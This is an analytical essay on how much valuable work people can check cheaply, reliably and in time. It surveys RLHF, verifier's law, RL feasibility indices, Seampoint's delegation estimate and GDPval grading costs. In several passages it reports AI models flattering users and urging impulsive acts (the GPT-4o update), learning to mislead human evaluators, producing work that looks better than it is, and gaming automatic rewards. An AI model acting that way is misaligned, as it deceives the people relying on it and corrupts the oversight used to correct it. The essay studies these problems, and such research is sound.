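# How much valuable cognitive work can be checked cheaply and in time

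## What it means for work to be cheap to check, and why the share matters

AI companies train their systems partly by asking people which answers they prefer and making answers of that kind more common. This works well when people can tell good work from bad, but otherwise it may teach the system to produce work that merely looks good. One proposal for avoiding this is for developers to reward a system for human approval only on tasks whose results people can verify.

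A developer who accepts the proposed rule gives up the value of the work it excludes. If people can check most economically and strategically important work cheaply, reliably and in time, that loss is small. If they can check only a small part of it, the rule excludes much of what customers and governments want AI for, and few developers would keep to it for long. Whether developers follow the rule therefore depends a good deal on the fraction of important work that can be checked this way, called the checkable share.

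### Why approval can reward the wrong thing

Reinforcement learning (RL) trains a model by rewarding the attempts that score well. OpenAI's *Expanding on what we missed with sycophancy* (2025) describes how the developer gives the model a prompt, rates its responses using a set of reward signals, and updates the model to make the higher-rated responses more likely and the lower-rated ones less likely.

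Most tasks, unlike a sum or a chess game, have no readily available score. *Scalable agent alignment via reward modeling* (Leike, Krueger and colleagues, 2018) proposed getting one from the user. The user's feedback trains a second model, the reward model, to predict what the user would approve. The reward model then scores the attempts, because no person could rate them all. *Training language models to follow instructions with human feedback* (Ouyang, Wu and colleagues, 2022) applied the idea to language models, using people's rankings of different outputs. Evaluators preferred the answers of the resulting model, InstructGPT, to those of GPT-3, a model more than a hundred times its size.

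OpenAI's *Our approach to alignment research* says the method is fundamentally limited because it assumes people can accurately evaluate what the systems do, and warns that models might learn to tell evaluators what they want to hear.

In April 2025 OpenAI updated GPT-4o, then the model behind ChatGPT, and among other changes added a reward signal based on users' thumbs-up and thumbs-down clicks. The updated model flattered people, validated their doubts and urged impulsive actions, and OpenAI began withdrawing it within days. OpenAI thought that several changes had together caused this and that user feedback, which sometimes favours agreeable answers, had probably amplified it. Before the launch, automated evaluations had generally looked good and users in a small trial had seemed to like the model. Some expert testers had felt that its behaviour was slightly off, but OpenAI launched it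 anyway.

An often-cited laboratory test of the same worry is less reliable. In *Language Models Learn to Mislead Humans via RLHF*, Wen, Zhong and colleagues (2024) used reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF) to train models to answer questions about long stories and to write programs. They paid people to judge the results, allowing three minutes for each answer and ten for each program. After training, people approved the models' work more often, by 6 to 14 percentage points depending on the set-up, but correctness barely changed. The share of wrong outputs that people judged correct rose by about 24 points on the story questions and 18 on the programs.

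Aaryan Chandna, Lukas Fluri and Micah Carroll later examined the code. They report in *Is the evidence in 'Language Models Learn to Mislead Humans via RLHF' valid?* that the training software cut the stories so short that the remaining text was enough to answer only about one question in eight, and that the reward model never saw the story at all. A model trained under those conditions can learn to sound right but has no way to learn to be right. When they restored the full text, used a newer base model and changed the prompting, accuracy rose from 49% to 72% over training. They repeated only one of the three set-ups, and without human judges. In a reply printed in *Do language models really learn to mislead humans via RLHF*, Wen and colleagues defend the design, arguing that cutting text short is common practice and that withholding the story imitates a rater who has no time to read it.

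The original percentages are therefore poor evidence of how often ordinary approval training misleads people, though the critics accept that the incentive exists. The critics' own runs bear more directly on the proposal. With the newer model, training raised accuracy a great deal when the scorer could see the text that settled the question, but barely above chance when the researchers removed that text again.

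Ryan Greenblatt's *Current AIs seem pretty misaligned to me* (Redwood Research, 2026) gives a more recent and less controlled account. Working with Anthropic's Claude Opus 4.5 and 4.6, he found that the apparent quality of outputs was improving faster than their actual quality, especially on work that is hard to check. He suspects the cause is how developers grade such work in RL. This is one heavy user's impression of models that have since been succeeded by newer ones, and he acknowledges that his way of working brings the problem out. He thought it about 70% likely that the behaviour would be greatly reduced within a year on work like his, and very likely that something similar would persist on work where experts disagree and a quick look can't settle the matter.

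*Automated Alignment is Harder Than You Think* (Bowkis, Buhl and colleagues at the UK's AI Security Institute, 2026) explains why the problem should be worst in that case. Training on human feedback removes the mistakes that reviewers notice, so the ones that survive tend to be those reviewers miss. The reliability of a check therefore depends on the work being checked. A reviewer who catches nine in ten faults in ordinary work may catch far fewer in work that training has shaped to get past reviewers.

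A task can be verifiable even if no mechanical check exists for it. Bowkis and colleagues distinguish crisp tasks, such as proving a theorem, from fuzzy ones that lack clear criteria, and they point out that people judge some fuzzy tasks well. For example, almost anyone can tell whether a photograph contains a bus, though it is hard to write down a rule for doing so. The proposal includes such tasks and excludes those on which human judgement is systematically wrong. *Alignment remains a hard, unsolved problem* explains why this limit matters to a developer. As long as a person can read a transcript and see directly whether something is wrong, the developer can fix the fault and try again. Once people can no longer do this, the developer doesn't know what to fix. The essay places the models of its time well within the range that people can check this way, which is hard to reconcile with Greenblatt's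 experience on difficult projects.

An AI system can still be useful at a task left out of approval training. Its skill may carry over from tasks that people can check, or come from imitating human examples. But as Bowkis and colleagues observe, a developer who cannot evaluate the work cannot measure directly whether the skill carried over. A developer might also relax the rule. *More Powerful, Less Verifiable?* (2026) tests a training method for models that handle images as well as text. The method penalizes wrong answers more heavily on questions where people are bad at spotting errors. A blinded study with human judges gave some evidence that the remaining errors became easier to spot. For both reasons, the value of the excluded work is best read as an upper limit on the value lost under the proposal, and it is unknown how far the actual loss falls below that limit.

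### Cost, delay and reliability

A check is any procedure for finding out whether a piece of work is good enough, such as a test, a review, an experiment, or waiting for the outcome. The ground truth is the fact about the work's quality that the check is meant to reveal. A check can fall short in three ways.

A check can cost too much. The checking ratio is the cost of checking a piece of work divided by the cost of doing it. Suppose a friend counts a large jar of coins and reports the total. The obvious check is to count the coins again. Recounting gives an answer the same evening, and the answer is nearly always right, but it takes about as long as the first count. The ratio is therefore about one, and the friend's help has saved nothing.

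A check can come too late. Delay is the time between finishing the work and having a usable verdict on it. Someone who pays a gardener to plant tulip bulbs in October can check the job quickly and reliably by looking at the flower bed, but only in spring.

A check can also be wrong. Its reliability is how often its verdict is right, counting both bad work passed and good work rejected as errors. Sniffing leftover chicken takes a second, but it misses some chicken that will make people ill, because many of the bacteria responsible have no smell.

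The two kinds of error, passing faulty work and rejecting sound work, are worth measuring separately because a single accuracy figure can hide one of them. If 95 of every 100 reports are sound, a reviewer who approves every report without reading it is right 95% of the time but catches no faults. In training, passing faulty work is especially harmful because the model is rewarded for the fault.

Delay and cost can both prevent work from being checked, but they have different remedies. A firm with more money can usually hire another reviewer, but it can seldom get the result of a two-year project this month. Some writers count delay as a cost, which is a fair description of a firm's accounts. In the economic model of *Some Simple Economics of AGI* (2026), slow feedback and the high price of scarce experts both raise the cost of verification, sometimes until checking is possible but no longer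 worth paying for.

### Problems that are easier or harder to check than to solve

The checking ratio varies enormously from one problem to the next. One example in AI researcher Jason Wei's *Asymmetry of verification and verifier's law* (2025) is sudoku, which takes many trials to solve but is trivial to check. Cook (2024) gives a more extreme example in *Asymmetric generation / verification costs*. Recovering two prime numbers of a thousand digits each from their product is practically impossible, but confirming a proposed answer takes a split second.

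Checking the sum of two 900-digit numbers takes about as much work as computing it, so the ratio of checking work to original work is near one. For some work the ratio is well above one. Wei gives two examples. An essay full of factual claims may take longer to fact-check than it took to write. Anyone can invent a new diet in a sentence, but testing it would take researchers years and far more work.

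These ratios are not fixed, because preparation can lower them. An answer key makes a competition problem trivial to mark, as Wei notes, and a good set of test cases does nearly the same for a coding exercise. Whether the preparation is worth it depends on how often the check will be used. If preparing the check costs F, each use of it costs c, and the same check serves n pieces of work that each cost d to do, then

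checking ratio = (c + F/n) / d

Suppose that writing the tests for a program takes 20 hours, writing the program takes 10, and running the tests takes almost no time. The ratio of checking time to writing time is 2 for one program and 0.002 for a thousand attempts at the same program. In RL, a model attempts the same task many times, so the time spent writing tests is spread across those attempts, whereas a firm that needs the program once has to spend all 20 hours on that one program. Checking the same task can therefore take much less time per attempt in training than in use.

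How easily an answer can be checked also depends on its form. Leike and colleagues built their plan on the assumption, still disputed, that for many tasks evaluating an outcome is easier than producing it. They named yes-or-no answers as an exception, because a bare yes or no gives the checker almost nothing to examine. They proposed asking for an explanation too, since an explanation is typically easier to evaluate than to produce. That helps only if the checker can recognize a bad explanation, and *More Powerful, Less Verifiable?* cites studies in which convincing explanations led people to accept wrong answers, or made them more confident without making them more accurate.

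### Why ease of checking may decide what AI learns

Wei concludes that the easier a task is to verify, the easier it is to train an AI system to do it. He calls this verifier's law. He lists five properties that help: everyone agrees on what a good solution is, a check takes seconds, many checks can run at once, the result of a check closely tracks the solution's quality, and solutions can be ranked rather than just passed or failed. He predicts that AI will solve every task that is both solvable and easy to verify.

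Wei's main evidence is that most AI benchmarks have been easy to verify and that AI systems have so far solved them. Wei himself notes that hard-to-verify benchmarks would struggle to become popular, which weakens this evidence, because a list of famous solved benchmarks would then consist mostly of verifiable tasks whether or not his law were true. His proposed mechanism is more persuasive. A fast, accurate score lets a model take many informative learning steps.

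Andrej Karpathy, a founding member of OpenAI, takes a similar view in *Verifiability*. Early computers automated work that people could specify as a procedure, such as bookkeeping and typing. Karpathy argues that AI now automates work that people can verify, because a model can practise it. The practice environment must be resettable, so that a new attempt can start; efficient, so that many attempts are possible; and rewardable, so that an automatic process can score each one. He writes that models improve rapidly on such tasks and may surpass the best experts, while their progress on creative and strategic work lags.

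Cost, delay and reliability don't cover resettability, the ability to return to the same starting point and try again. A manager who hires the wrong person cannot go back and interview the other candidate, so even a prompt and accurate verdict would leave little room for practice. Both writers also set a stricter standard than most employers need. A verdict that takes a week would be too slow for Wei's training loop but fast enough for an accounts department.

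Karpathy includes the amount of time people spend watching videos among his verifiable tasks. That is easy to measure, but it is a proxy, a stand-in for the result that matters. A viewer may watch for three hours and regret it. Code and mathematics have a milder version of the same problem. Damani, Puri and colleagues (2026) observe in *Right in the Right Way* that RL with automatic scoring improves only what the score covers. Style and structure suffer, answers become more alike, and models find ways to get the reward without doing the job. To address this, they add a second model that learns to tell human writing from machine writing, and they reward the first model for passing as human. A task may therefore count as checkable even when people can check only part of what makes the work good.

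If Wei and Karpathy are right, the proposal sacrifices less than it first appears to, since AI systems would be weakest on the excluded work anyway. Commercial pressure may still pull developers and their customers towards that work. *Some Simple Economics of AGI* predicts that as automation gets cheaper, firms will use unverified AI output rather than slow down to verify it.

### Computing the checkable share

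To turn all this into a number, an analyst lists the tasks, chooses a cut-off for each of the three dimensions, and gives every task a value weight, which is what the task counts for: one each, or the hours it takes, or the wages it earns, or what is at stake in its result. Then

checkable share = sum of the weights of the tasks that meet all three cut-offs / sum of the weights of all tasks

For a whole economy, the list can come from O*NET, the US Department of Labor's database of occupations and their tasks. Published estimates of the share exist, but the arithmetic is easier to follow for a single firm. The firm and all the figures in the table below are invented. The example uses cut-offs of at most 0.25 for the checking ratio, at most a week for the delay and at least 90% for reliability.

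| Task | Share of pay | Checking ratio | Delay | Reliability | Weight if strategy counts for 40% |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Invoices | 30% | 0.05 | 1 day | 99% | 20% |
| Software | 25% | 0.20 | 2 days | 92% | 16.7% |
| Market analysis | 20% | 0.60 | 3 days | 91% | 13.3% |
| Hiring | 15% | 0.10 | 1 year | 75% | 10% |
| Strategy | 10% | 0.30 | 3 years | 60% | 40% |

Only invoices and software meet all three cut-offs. Weighted by pay, the checkable share is 30% plus 25%, or 55%.

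Suppose the firm's software runs medical equipment, and the owner requires 95% reliability. Software no longer qualifies, and the share falls to 30%. Another owner might keep the original reliability cut-off but accept more expensive checks, up to a ratio of 0.6. Market analysis then qualifies, and the share rises to 75%.

The weights matter just as much. Pay measures what the firm spends on a task, which can be far from what it loses when the task goes badly. A mistaken strategy, for example, can make a year of good software worthless. Suppose the owner therefore raises the weight of strategy from 10% to 40% to reflect what is at stake. The other four tasks fall from 90% of the total to 60%, with each keeping two thirds of its old weight. Invoices and software, which pass the original cut-offs, now make up about 37% of the total. Only invoices also pass the 95% reliability cut-off, and they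 make up 20%.

The share ranges from 20% to 75% across these versions, though the staff do the same work and the checks perform equally well. The choice of cut-offs and weights can change the share as much as any fact about the tasks, so two analysts who agree on every entry in the table could still disagree about whether the proposal is affordable.

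## Two attempts to score every task in the US economy

The invented firm had only five kinds of work, each with a known cost of checking. O*NET lists nearly 19,000 tasks for the US economy, but doesn't record how long any of them takes to do or to check. Anyone who wants a national estimate must therefore judge each task from a description about a sentence long.

In *What Can Machines Learn and What Does It Mean for Occupations* (2018), Erik Brynjolfsson, Tom Mitchell and Daniel Rock rated 18,156 O*NET tasks for how well they suited machine learning. People scored the tasks on a 23-question rubric, and according to MIT the researchers collected the answers through a crowdsourcing platform. Tyna Eloundou and colleagues later had both people and GPT-4 judge whether a language model could at least halve the time each task takes. Since then, many researchers have used only language models to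 rate tasks.

Those projects assessed what a machine could do. Two estimates from 2026 also account for whether anyone could tell if the work was done well. The RL Feasibility Index scores tasks by how well they suit reinforcement learning. The advisory firm Seampoint estimates how much work organizations could safely hand over to AI.

### The RL Feasibility Index

Moreira Tomei and Klein Teeselink (2026), in *What Jobs Can AI Learn?*, start from the idea, close to Wei's verifier's law, that AI will improve fastest at the tasks developers can turn into training exercises. For each of 17,951 tasks in 894 occupations, they asked a language model how feasible it would be to build such an exercise in software. They gave the model the occupation as well as the task, because the same words can describe different work. To prepare a report, for example, a statistical assistant formats tables of numbers,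 while a chief sustainability officer weighs qualitative evidence and the views of many interested parties.

The model first checked whether a task requires a body. Tasks that do, such as laying stone, got an index of zero and no further scores. For each remaining task, the model considered what the task produces and what would make it hard to verify. It then gave eight scores from 1 to 10, writing a short justification before each. The means below cover only these remaining tasks and come from an early round of scoring by Google's Gemini 2.5 Flash.

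| Dimension | What earns a score of 10 | Mean score |
|---|---|---|
| Verification method | A program can check the result with certainty | 4.5 |
| Simulability | The work is already digital and cheap to replicate | 5.4 |
| Observability | All the relevant information exists in digital form | 5.5 |
| Task variability | Every instance has the same structure | 3.7 |
| Decision depth | A single step leads from input to output | 4.4 |
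| Feedback | Signals arrive at once and cover every step | 4.6 |
| Tool access | The work consists of text or code, or runs through a machine interface | 6.1 |
| Output tangibility | The work leaves a self-contained product to grade | 6.4 |

The index is the plain average of the eight scores, rescaled to run from 0 to 100:

index = (average score − 1) / 9 × 100

In the early round, 40.7% of tasks failed the physical gate. Moreira Tomei and Klein Teeselink have since repeated the scoring with the newer Gemini 3.8 Flash, and 43.9% of tasks failed. Their main results now use that round. The newer model also scored verification lower relative to the other dimensions, making it one of the two lowest-scoring dimensions, along with task variability. In the early round, decision depth was in the bottom two instead of verification.

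By these scores, digital work usually produces something to inspect, but inspecting it often doesn't settle whether the work is good. Output tangibility has the highest mean of the eight, and verification has one of the lower means. For example, a marketing plan is a tangible document, but two experienced marketers may disagree about whether it will sell anything.

Moreira Tomei and Klein Teeselink set no cut-off above which a task counts as verifiable, so they don't publish the share of tasks that are. Their verification scores still allow a rough estimate. In the early round, the median score for digital tasks was 4 and the upper quartile was 6, so a cut-off of 6 would count between a quarter and half of digital tasks as verifiable. A cut-off of 7 would count at most a quarter. About 59% of all tasks passed the gate, so a quarter of digital tasks is roughly 15% of the full list.

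That 15% does not measure the share of work that can be checked cheaply and in time. Nobody has established what a verification score of 6 means in hours or money, and none of the eight dimensions compares the cost of checking with the cost of doing the work. Only the feedback score accounts for delay, and it combines how soon a verdict arrives with how detailed it is. The researchers told the model to allow for methods that could plausibly exist within five years, including AI judges. A task can therefore score well because a machine may soon be able to grade it, while the proposal to limit approval training depends on what people can verify. The physical gate also lowers scores for reasons unrelated to checking, so washing dishes scores zero even though anyone can see whether a plate is clean.

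Moreira Tomei and Klein Teeselink linked the index to 94.5 million US job records to see who does the trainable work. The average index is 37.0 for entry-level positions, 42.9 for mid-level positions and 34.2 for executives. It follows a similar pattern with pay, rising from 34.2 in the lowest-paid tenth of positions to 42.7 in the eighth tenth, then falling to 39.0 in the highest-paid tenth.

The low figure for executives fits the worry that the proposal would exclude strategically important work, since the results of executive decisions tend to come slowly and have many causes. But the figure is weaker evidence than it seems, because every position takes the score of its occupation. A newly hired software developer and one with twenty years' experience count as equally trainable, so the differences between levels reflect only which occupations are common at each level. Entry-level jobs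 probably score below the middle partly because more of them are physical, which doesn't mean they are hard to check. The drop at the top of the pay scale is also small, under four points out of 100, and the researchers found no clear link between salary and the index after accounting for seniority.

The index differs from the older measure by Eloundou and colleagues mainly on digital tasks. Across occupations the two correlate at 0.88, mostly because physical work sits near zero on both. When Moreira Tomei and Klein Teeselink kept only digital tasks, the correlation fell to 0.15. Chief executives and musicians rank high on the older measure because a language model can help with much of their writing, but low on the index because there is no objective standard for their results. Power plant operators and railroad conductors rank low on the older measure because they write little, but high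 on the index because instruments show them almost immediately whether they have acted correctly.

If the 0.15 is right, estimates of how much digital work AI can speed up are a very weak guide to how much of it suits training, and they can't be used as a measure of checkability. But the figure should be treated with caution. It probably dates from the earlier round, because it covers 10,608 digital tasks, several hundred more than passed the gate in the newer one. It also includes manual occupations such as stone cutting, whose digital averages depend on one or two administrative tasks.

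### What an average can hide

A task that scored 2 on verification and 7 on each of the other seven dimensions would average 6.375, which gives an index of about 60. The mean for digital tasks in the early round was 45.5, so the task would rank as well suited to training even though a developer could hardly tell good attempts from bad ones.

Verification has limited influence on any task's index, since raising it from the lowest possible score to the highest adds only 12.5 points. A task with the lowest verification score and perfect scores elsewhere would get 87.5, well above the average of 76 for the tasks of data entry keyers, the top-ranked occupation.

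Moreira Tomei and Klein Teeselink defend equal weights by arguing that a task that is perfectly verifiable but impossible to simulate is no better for reinforcement learning than one that is perfectly simulable but impossible to verify. That is a fair reason to treat the two dimensions alike, but not to average them. If either failing is enough to make training impractical, both tasks should score near zero, and averaging moves their scores towards the middle. The paper itself describes a simulable environment as a prerequisite for practical training.

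The obvious alternative is to rate each task by its lowest score. The two rules can rank the same two tasks in opposite orders, as these invented scores show.

| Task | Verification | Each of the other seven | Index by average | Index by lowest score |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | 2 | 7 | 59.7 | 11.1 |
| B | 5 | 5 | 44.4 | 44.4 |

Someone choosing tasks for approval training would want B, where a reviewer has a moderate chance of recognizing good work. The checkable share's three cut-offs work like the lowest-score rule.

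Tasks as lopsided as A may be uncommon. Moreira Tomei and Klein Teeselink find that the eight dimensions tend to rise and fall together, and that a single underlying factor accounts for 69% of the variation in the scores. The choice of rule may therefore matter less for a broad ranking of occupations than the example suggests. But the scores may also move together because of how the researchers collected them. One model gives all eight scores in a single response, after reasoning about the task as a whole, so a general impression that the task is easy or hard could affect all of them. Human examiners have a similar problem when they mark several qualities of the same essay.

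### Seampoint's estimate

Seampoint's *The Distillation of Work* (2026) does judge each task by its worst score. Seampoint sells advice on which work to hand to AI and how to oversee it, so it has a commercial interest in concluding that oversight is what holds companies back. It funded and published the study itself, without peer review. The estimate is still worth examining because it treats the cost of checking separately and is expressed as a share of national wages.

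Seampoint considers four constraints that might stop an organization from delegating a task to AI:

- the consequence of an error, which is slight for a clumsy social media post and grave for a medical diagnosis;
- the cost of verification, meaning whether someone can check the output without redoing the work;
- accountability, where the law or the nature of the job requires a particular person to sign, decide or be present;
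- physical reality, where the task involves handling objects in unpredictable surroundings.

Four language models rated about 18,900 tasks, and Seampoint sorted the work into five categories, from full automation to work that only people should do. Under the firm's rule, one severe constraint is enough to keep a task with people, however mild the other three are (Whatcott, 2026, *The Backstory Behind "The Distillation of Work"*).

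By this method, work that accounts for 15.7% of US wages, or about $1.6 trillion a year, is ready to delegate now. Seampoint thinks AI could save about as much again on work where people stay closely involved. That second estimate depends on how much time AI is assumed to save once people have checked its output, so the combined total ranges from $2.47 trillion to $4.34 trillion.

Of the 15.7%, 10.0 points come from core work, the specialized duties that define an occupation, and 5.7 come from coordination work, such as scheduling, email and status updates. O*NET contains little about coordination, so Seampoint added its own tasks and estimated their share of each occupation, with estimates ranging from 5% to 75%. It then applied a coefficient to this work instead of assigning each task to a category. More than a third of the headline figure therefore depends on a general assumption about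 office overhead rather than on judgements about whether people can check a given task.

Outsiders can't easily test that assumption, because Seampoint offers its full method and task data only to partners. Whatcott writes that the firm added thousands of coordination tasks, but the final list is, puzzlingly, almost the same length as O*NET's. Seampoint may have dropped a similar number of tasks, since it covers somewhat fewer occupations than O*NET, but it doesn't say so.

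The 10.0% for core work is the more relevant figure for the proposal, but it probably underestimates how much core work people can check cheaply. A task counts only if it gets past all four constraints, and three of them are not about the cost of checking. For example, a colleague might be able to confirm a structural engineer's calculation quickly, but the calculation might still need a licensed engineer's stamp. Whatcott's data probably include such cases. He reports that 73% of the tasks most resistant to delegation cost about as much to check as to do, or more, so something else must make the other 27% hard to delegate.

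Errors in the ratings also push the figure down. Suppose a task should pass on all four constraints, but the raters have a 5% chance of wrongly failing it on each. If those mistakes are independent, the task passes only 81% of the time. Under a rule based on the worst constraint, one wrong rating is enough to fail the task, whereas averaging would dilute the error.

Seampoint's constraints don't cover how long a verdict takes, so work whose quality becomes clear only after a year could still count as ready, provided that someone can check it cheaply then. The rubric also doesn't cover how often the check gives the right answer. Cut-offs for delay and accuracy would exclude some of the tasks that Seampoint counts, but the published figures are not enough to tell whether these outweigh the tasks it wrongly leaves out.

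Whatcott writes that Seampoint gave the four constraints equal weight, yet discovered that the effort needed to check a task predicted resistance to delegation better than any other constraint. Of the tasks Seampoint judged ready, 90% take trivial effort to check.

Much of this follows from the scoring rule. A task that is expensive to check cannot count as ready, so the ready tasks will mostly be cheap to check. The same is true of the other three constraints. The rule doesn't determine which constraint will be severe most often, so it is informative that the language models rated checking as expensive in more of the resistant work than Whatcott expected. But Seampoint assigned work to the resistant category itself rather than observing resistance in companies. To show that checking costs hold back the use of AI, it would have to compare its ratings with the tasks that companies have and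 haven't handed over to AI.

Whatcott's examples are more persuasive than his percentages. He describes three requests that one software developer might make. In the first, an AI system writes a test for an existing function, and the developer runs it and sees at once whether it passes. In the second, the system suggests why payments occasionally time out, and the developer needs to know a lot about the network and the program to judge whether the suggestion is right. In the third, the system proposes a security design for sensitive data, which an architect can approve only by thinking through every threat again. The checking ratio ranges from almost zero to about one across these requests, and a single score for software developers would not reflect that range.

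### Language models as raters of work

Both estimates depend on language models' judgments of work, based only on short descriptions of it. Seampoint cites agreement between its four models as evidence of quality, reporting a kappa of 0.81, where 0 means no more agreement than chance and 1 means complete agreement. But that figure measures agreement on how to classify AI systems. For the scores on how far AI could take over a task, Seampoint reports a Cronbach's alpha of 0.88, a statistic that rises with the number of raters. With four raters, that alpha corresponds to an average correlation of about 0.65 between any two of them, which is respectable but much less impressive than 0.88 suggests.

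The RL Feasibility Index does better by this standard. Moreira Tomei and Klein Teeselink repeated the scoring with GPT-5.6 Luna and GLM-5.3, and the occupation scores correlated with their main model's at 0.971 and 0.965. For single tasks, the correlations were between 0.868 and 0.898. Some of this agreement comes from the physical gate, where clear cases such as dishwashing are easy to judge and the models agreed on about 94% of tasks.

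Even if two models rank tasks in the same order, they can put different shares of tasks above a fixed cut-off, because one may score every task slightly higher. GLM-5.3 gave occupations an average score of 33.1, against 29.0 for Gemini 3.8 Flash. Moreira Tomei and Klein Teeselink also cite a much larger disagreement, which Yin and colleagues found when they had three models apply the rubric of Eloundou and colleagues to the same O*NET tasks. The models agreed on only 57% to 73% of the labels, and average exposure ranged from 0.14 to 0.51 depending on the model.

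*AI and the Division of Labor in Public Sector Jobs and Teams* (2025) reports a correlation of 0.68 between ratings from two current models made by different companies, which disagreed most sharply about administrative and clerical duties. The models rated exposure to AI, not checking, but clerical work is also near the top of the RL Feasibility Index and includes the payment processing and document sorting that make up much of what Seampoint calls ready. Disagreement between raters about this work could therefore change either estimate considerably.

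Even if the models agreed completely, they could all be wrong, because they learned from similar text and may share misconceptions. *Nine Raters, One Index* (2025) tested nine models from three companies on 1,100 combinations of task and occupation, and concedes that a bias common to all nine would remain undetected. *Who Counts as Exposed?* (2026) similarly warns that when more models are used to settle disputed labels, their agreement may show only how a 2026 model applies the rubric.

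Schaal (2025), in *A theory-based AI automation exposure index*, compared three models and found that Gemini 2.5 Flash rated jobs with "technician" in their titles as far more exposed than the other two did, whether the technician worked in a pharmacy, a library or a forest. Its ratings seemed to depend on the job title rather than the work. Schaal could spot this because the other models disagreed, but the comparison would not have revealed an error that all three shared. Gemini 2.5 Flash also produced the mean scores for verification and feedback in the RL Feasibility Index, though Schaal used a different rubric, and nobody has shown that the model made the same error there.

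Comparing the models' ratings with human ratings is an improvement. In *The Delegation Divide*, Espinal Maya and Jiménez Londoño (2026) had two models rate how much of each O*NET task an AI agent could take over, then obtained a blind human rating of 300 tasks. The human rating agreed with the models' consensus with a kappa of 0.85, higher than the 0.77 between the two models. Moreira Tomei and Klein Teeselink have not yet made such a comparison but name validation by human experts as a next step.

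But human raters who work from the same short descriptions may share the models' blind spots. *Execution and Evaluation* (2026), which separates tasks of doing work from tasks of evaluating it, compares a model's scores with people's but explicitly does not treat the average human score as the truth. A person who has never audited a hospital's accounts can't tell from one sentence how many hours it would take to find a mistake in them. To find out, someone has to do the checking and time it. The graders of the GDPval benchmark, who judged samples of professional work, come closer to that than any index does.

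### How weights and rubrics change the answer

Even if all the ratings were correct, the results would still depend on the choice of weights. Bouquet and Sheffi (2026), in *Measuring the Intensive Margin of Work*, kept the exposure labels of Eloundou and colleagues and changed only the weights. Tasks that software with a built-in language model could speed up by half or more make up 42% of US employment but 52% of the wage bill, because better-paid people do more of them. Work that language models can't speed up much makes up 42.9% of employment but only 33.6% of wages.

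These figures measure exposure, so they don't show whether the checkable share would rise or fall. But they are a reason not to compare Seampoint's 10.0% with the rough 15% derived from the RL Feasibility Index, because Seampoint weights by wages, while the index's quartiles count every task once.

Both kinds of weights require data on how people divide their time. O*NET surveys ask workers how often they do a task but not how long it takes. Bouquet and Sheffi convert the answers into yearly counts, from 1 for a task done once a year to 2,080 for one done every hour, and assume that every occurrence takes the same amount of time. They acknowledge that this may undercount rare work that takes a long time. For example, an annual budget that takes a manager six weeks counts once, while a daily email counts 260 times.

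The assumption is likely to matter most for the work at the centre of the debate over the proposal. Plans, major investments and senior appointments come up seldom and take a long time, so weights based on frequency will tend to understate them. Bouquet and Sheffi tested this by recalculating the weights with non-routine tasks lasting longer than routine ones. When non-routine tasks took twice as long, the original weights explained 86% of the variation in the new ones. When they took five times as long, the original weights explained 56%. The weights are thus fairly robust to modest differences in duration, but preparing a budget takes far more than five times as long as writing an email.

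Their results also suggest an easier way to improve both estimates. Of the roughly 8,500 tasks in their analysis, the top 850 account for 66.3% of the wage bill, and the top 85 for 22.6%. A few wrong ratings among those 85 could shift a national share by several percentage points. But a research team that could never measure what it costs to check 18,000 tasks might manage a few hundred, and would then have measured costs for the work that receives most of the pay.

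The wording of a rubric can matter even more than the weights. Espinal Maya and Jiménez Londoño estimate that 35.2% of working time worldwide is at their level of partial delegation or above, but only 2.5% is at full delegation. At the partial level, an AI agent carries out substantial steps by itself, but a person must still do something essential or review and correct the result. At the full level, the person only assigns the task and accepts the outcome. The first estimate is fourteen times the second, and much of the difference between the two levels is how much checking the person still has to do.

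Schaal's index shows that the choice of rubric can also change which work ranks highest. It scores O*NET tasks on four properties: how much trained workers differ in performance, how many digital examples exist, how much the task relies on experience that is hard to put into words, and how large an advantage the human brain still has over software. Management ranks among the most exposed kinds of work, along with science and engineering. But in the RL Feasibility Index, executives have the lowest average score of any seniority level, and chief executives are among the examples of people whose work AI can assist with but can't easily learn through reinforcement.

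Both indices are meant to cover more than what current systems can do, and both put construction near the bottom. They score management differently because they use different criteria. Schaal counts a wide gap between the best and worst performers as a sign that AI could take over a task, and managers do differ widely. But none of the four properties concerns verification. A rater can answer all of Schaal's questions about a chief executive without considering how long it would take to find out whether one of the executive's decisions was good.

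## Professional deliverables: what grading cost in the GDPval benchmark

OpenAI's GDPval benchmark compares AI models with people at office work. To rank the models, OpenAI paid experts to make nearly 14,000 comparisons between deliverables and recorded how long the comparisons took. OpenAI also knew roughly how long each task takes a person, so GDPval gives both the time to do the work and the time to check it, which O*NET-based indices do not.

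### How OpenAI built and graded the tasks

Patwardhan, Dias and colleagues (2025), in *GDPval*, began with the nine sectors that each contribute more than 5% of US GDP. From each sector they chose the mostly digital occupations with the highest total wages. This gave 44 occupations, whose workers together earn about $3 trillion a year.

Professionals with an average of 14 years' experience then wrote tasks based on their own past work. Each task has a request, usually with reference files, and a finished deliverable such as a slide deck or a spreadsheet. Every task went through at least three rounds of human review before it entered the benchmark. The full set has 1,320 tasks, and the results below come from a public subset of 220.

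An expert from the same occupation graded each task by reading the request and the files, then ranking two or more deliverables without being told which came from a person and which from a model. The experts may sometimes have guessed from clues such as the many dashes in the work of OpenAI's models, or xAI's Grok occasionally referring to itself by name.

### What a review cost

A professional took 404 minutes on average to do one of the 220 tasks, which costs $361 at the median wage for the occupation. An expert grading a task for the first time took 109 minutes, which cost $86. The checking ratio is therefore 0.27 by time (109/404) and 0.24 by cost (86/361). The invented firm's cut-off was 0.25, so this work would narrowly fail by time but narrowly pass by cost.

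The ratio is approximate. Software recorded the grading times, but the professionals who wrote the tasks reported from memory how long the work had taken, and colleagues then corrected obvious errors. Elsewhere, the paper gives the mean completion time for the same 220 tasks as 9.49 hours instead of 6.7, which would lower the ratio to 0.19.

The ratio of review time to task time is probably higher than average for short tasks, because a reviewer has to read the request and the files however short the task is. A quarter of the 220 tasks take less than about 2.4 hours. If reviewing a 2.4-hour task took the full 109 minutes, the ratio would be 0.76.

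The 109-minute figure also excludes some of what made the check possible. Each grader could compare the model's deliverable with a professional's version, and Patwardhan and colleagues used three graders for each model output. The ratio depends on how much of this counts as part of the check.

| What the check includes | Minutes | Checking ratio |
|---|---|---|
| One review | 109 | 0.27 |
| Reviews by three experts | 327 | 0.81 |
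| One review, plus making the professional's version | 513 | 1.27 |

A company that needs a report only once is unlikely to pay for a professional's version just to check the AI's. But if the same version is used to check a hundred training attempts at the task, the time spent writing it adds only about four minutes to each check, and the ratio falls back to 0.28. Reviewers can also work without a comparison, but GDPval doesn't show how long that takes or how well they do it.

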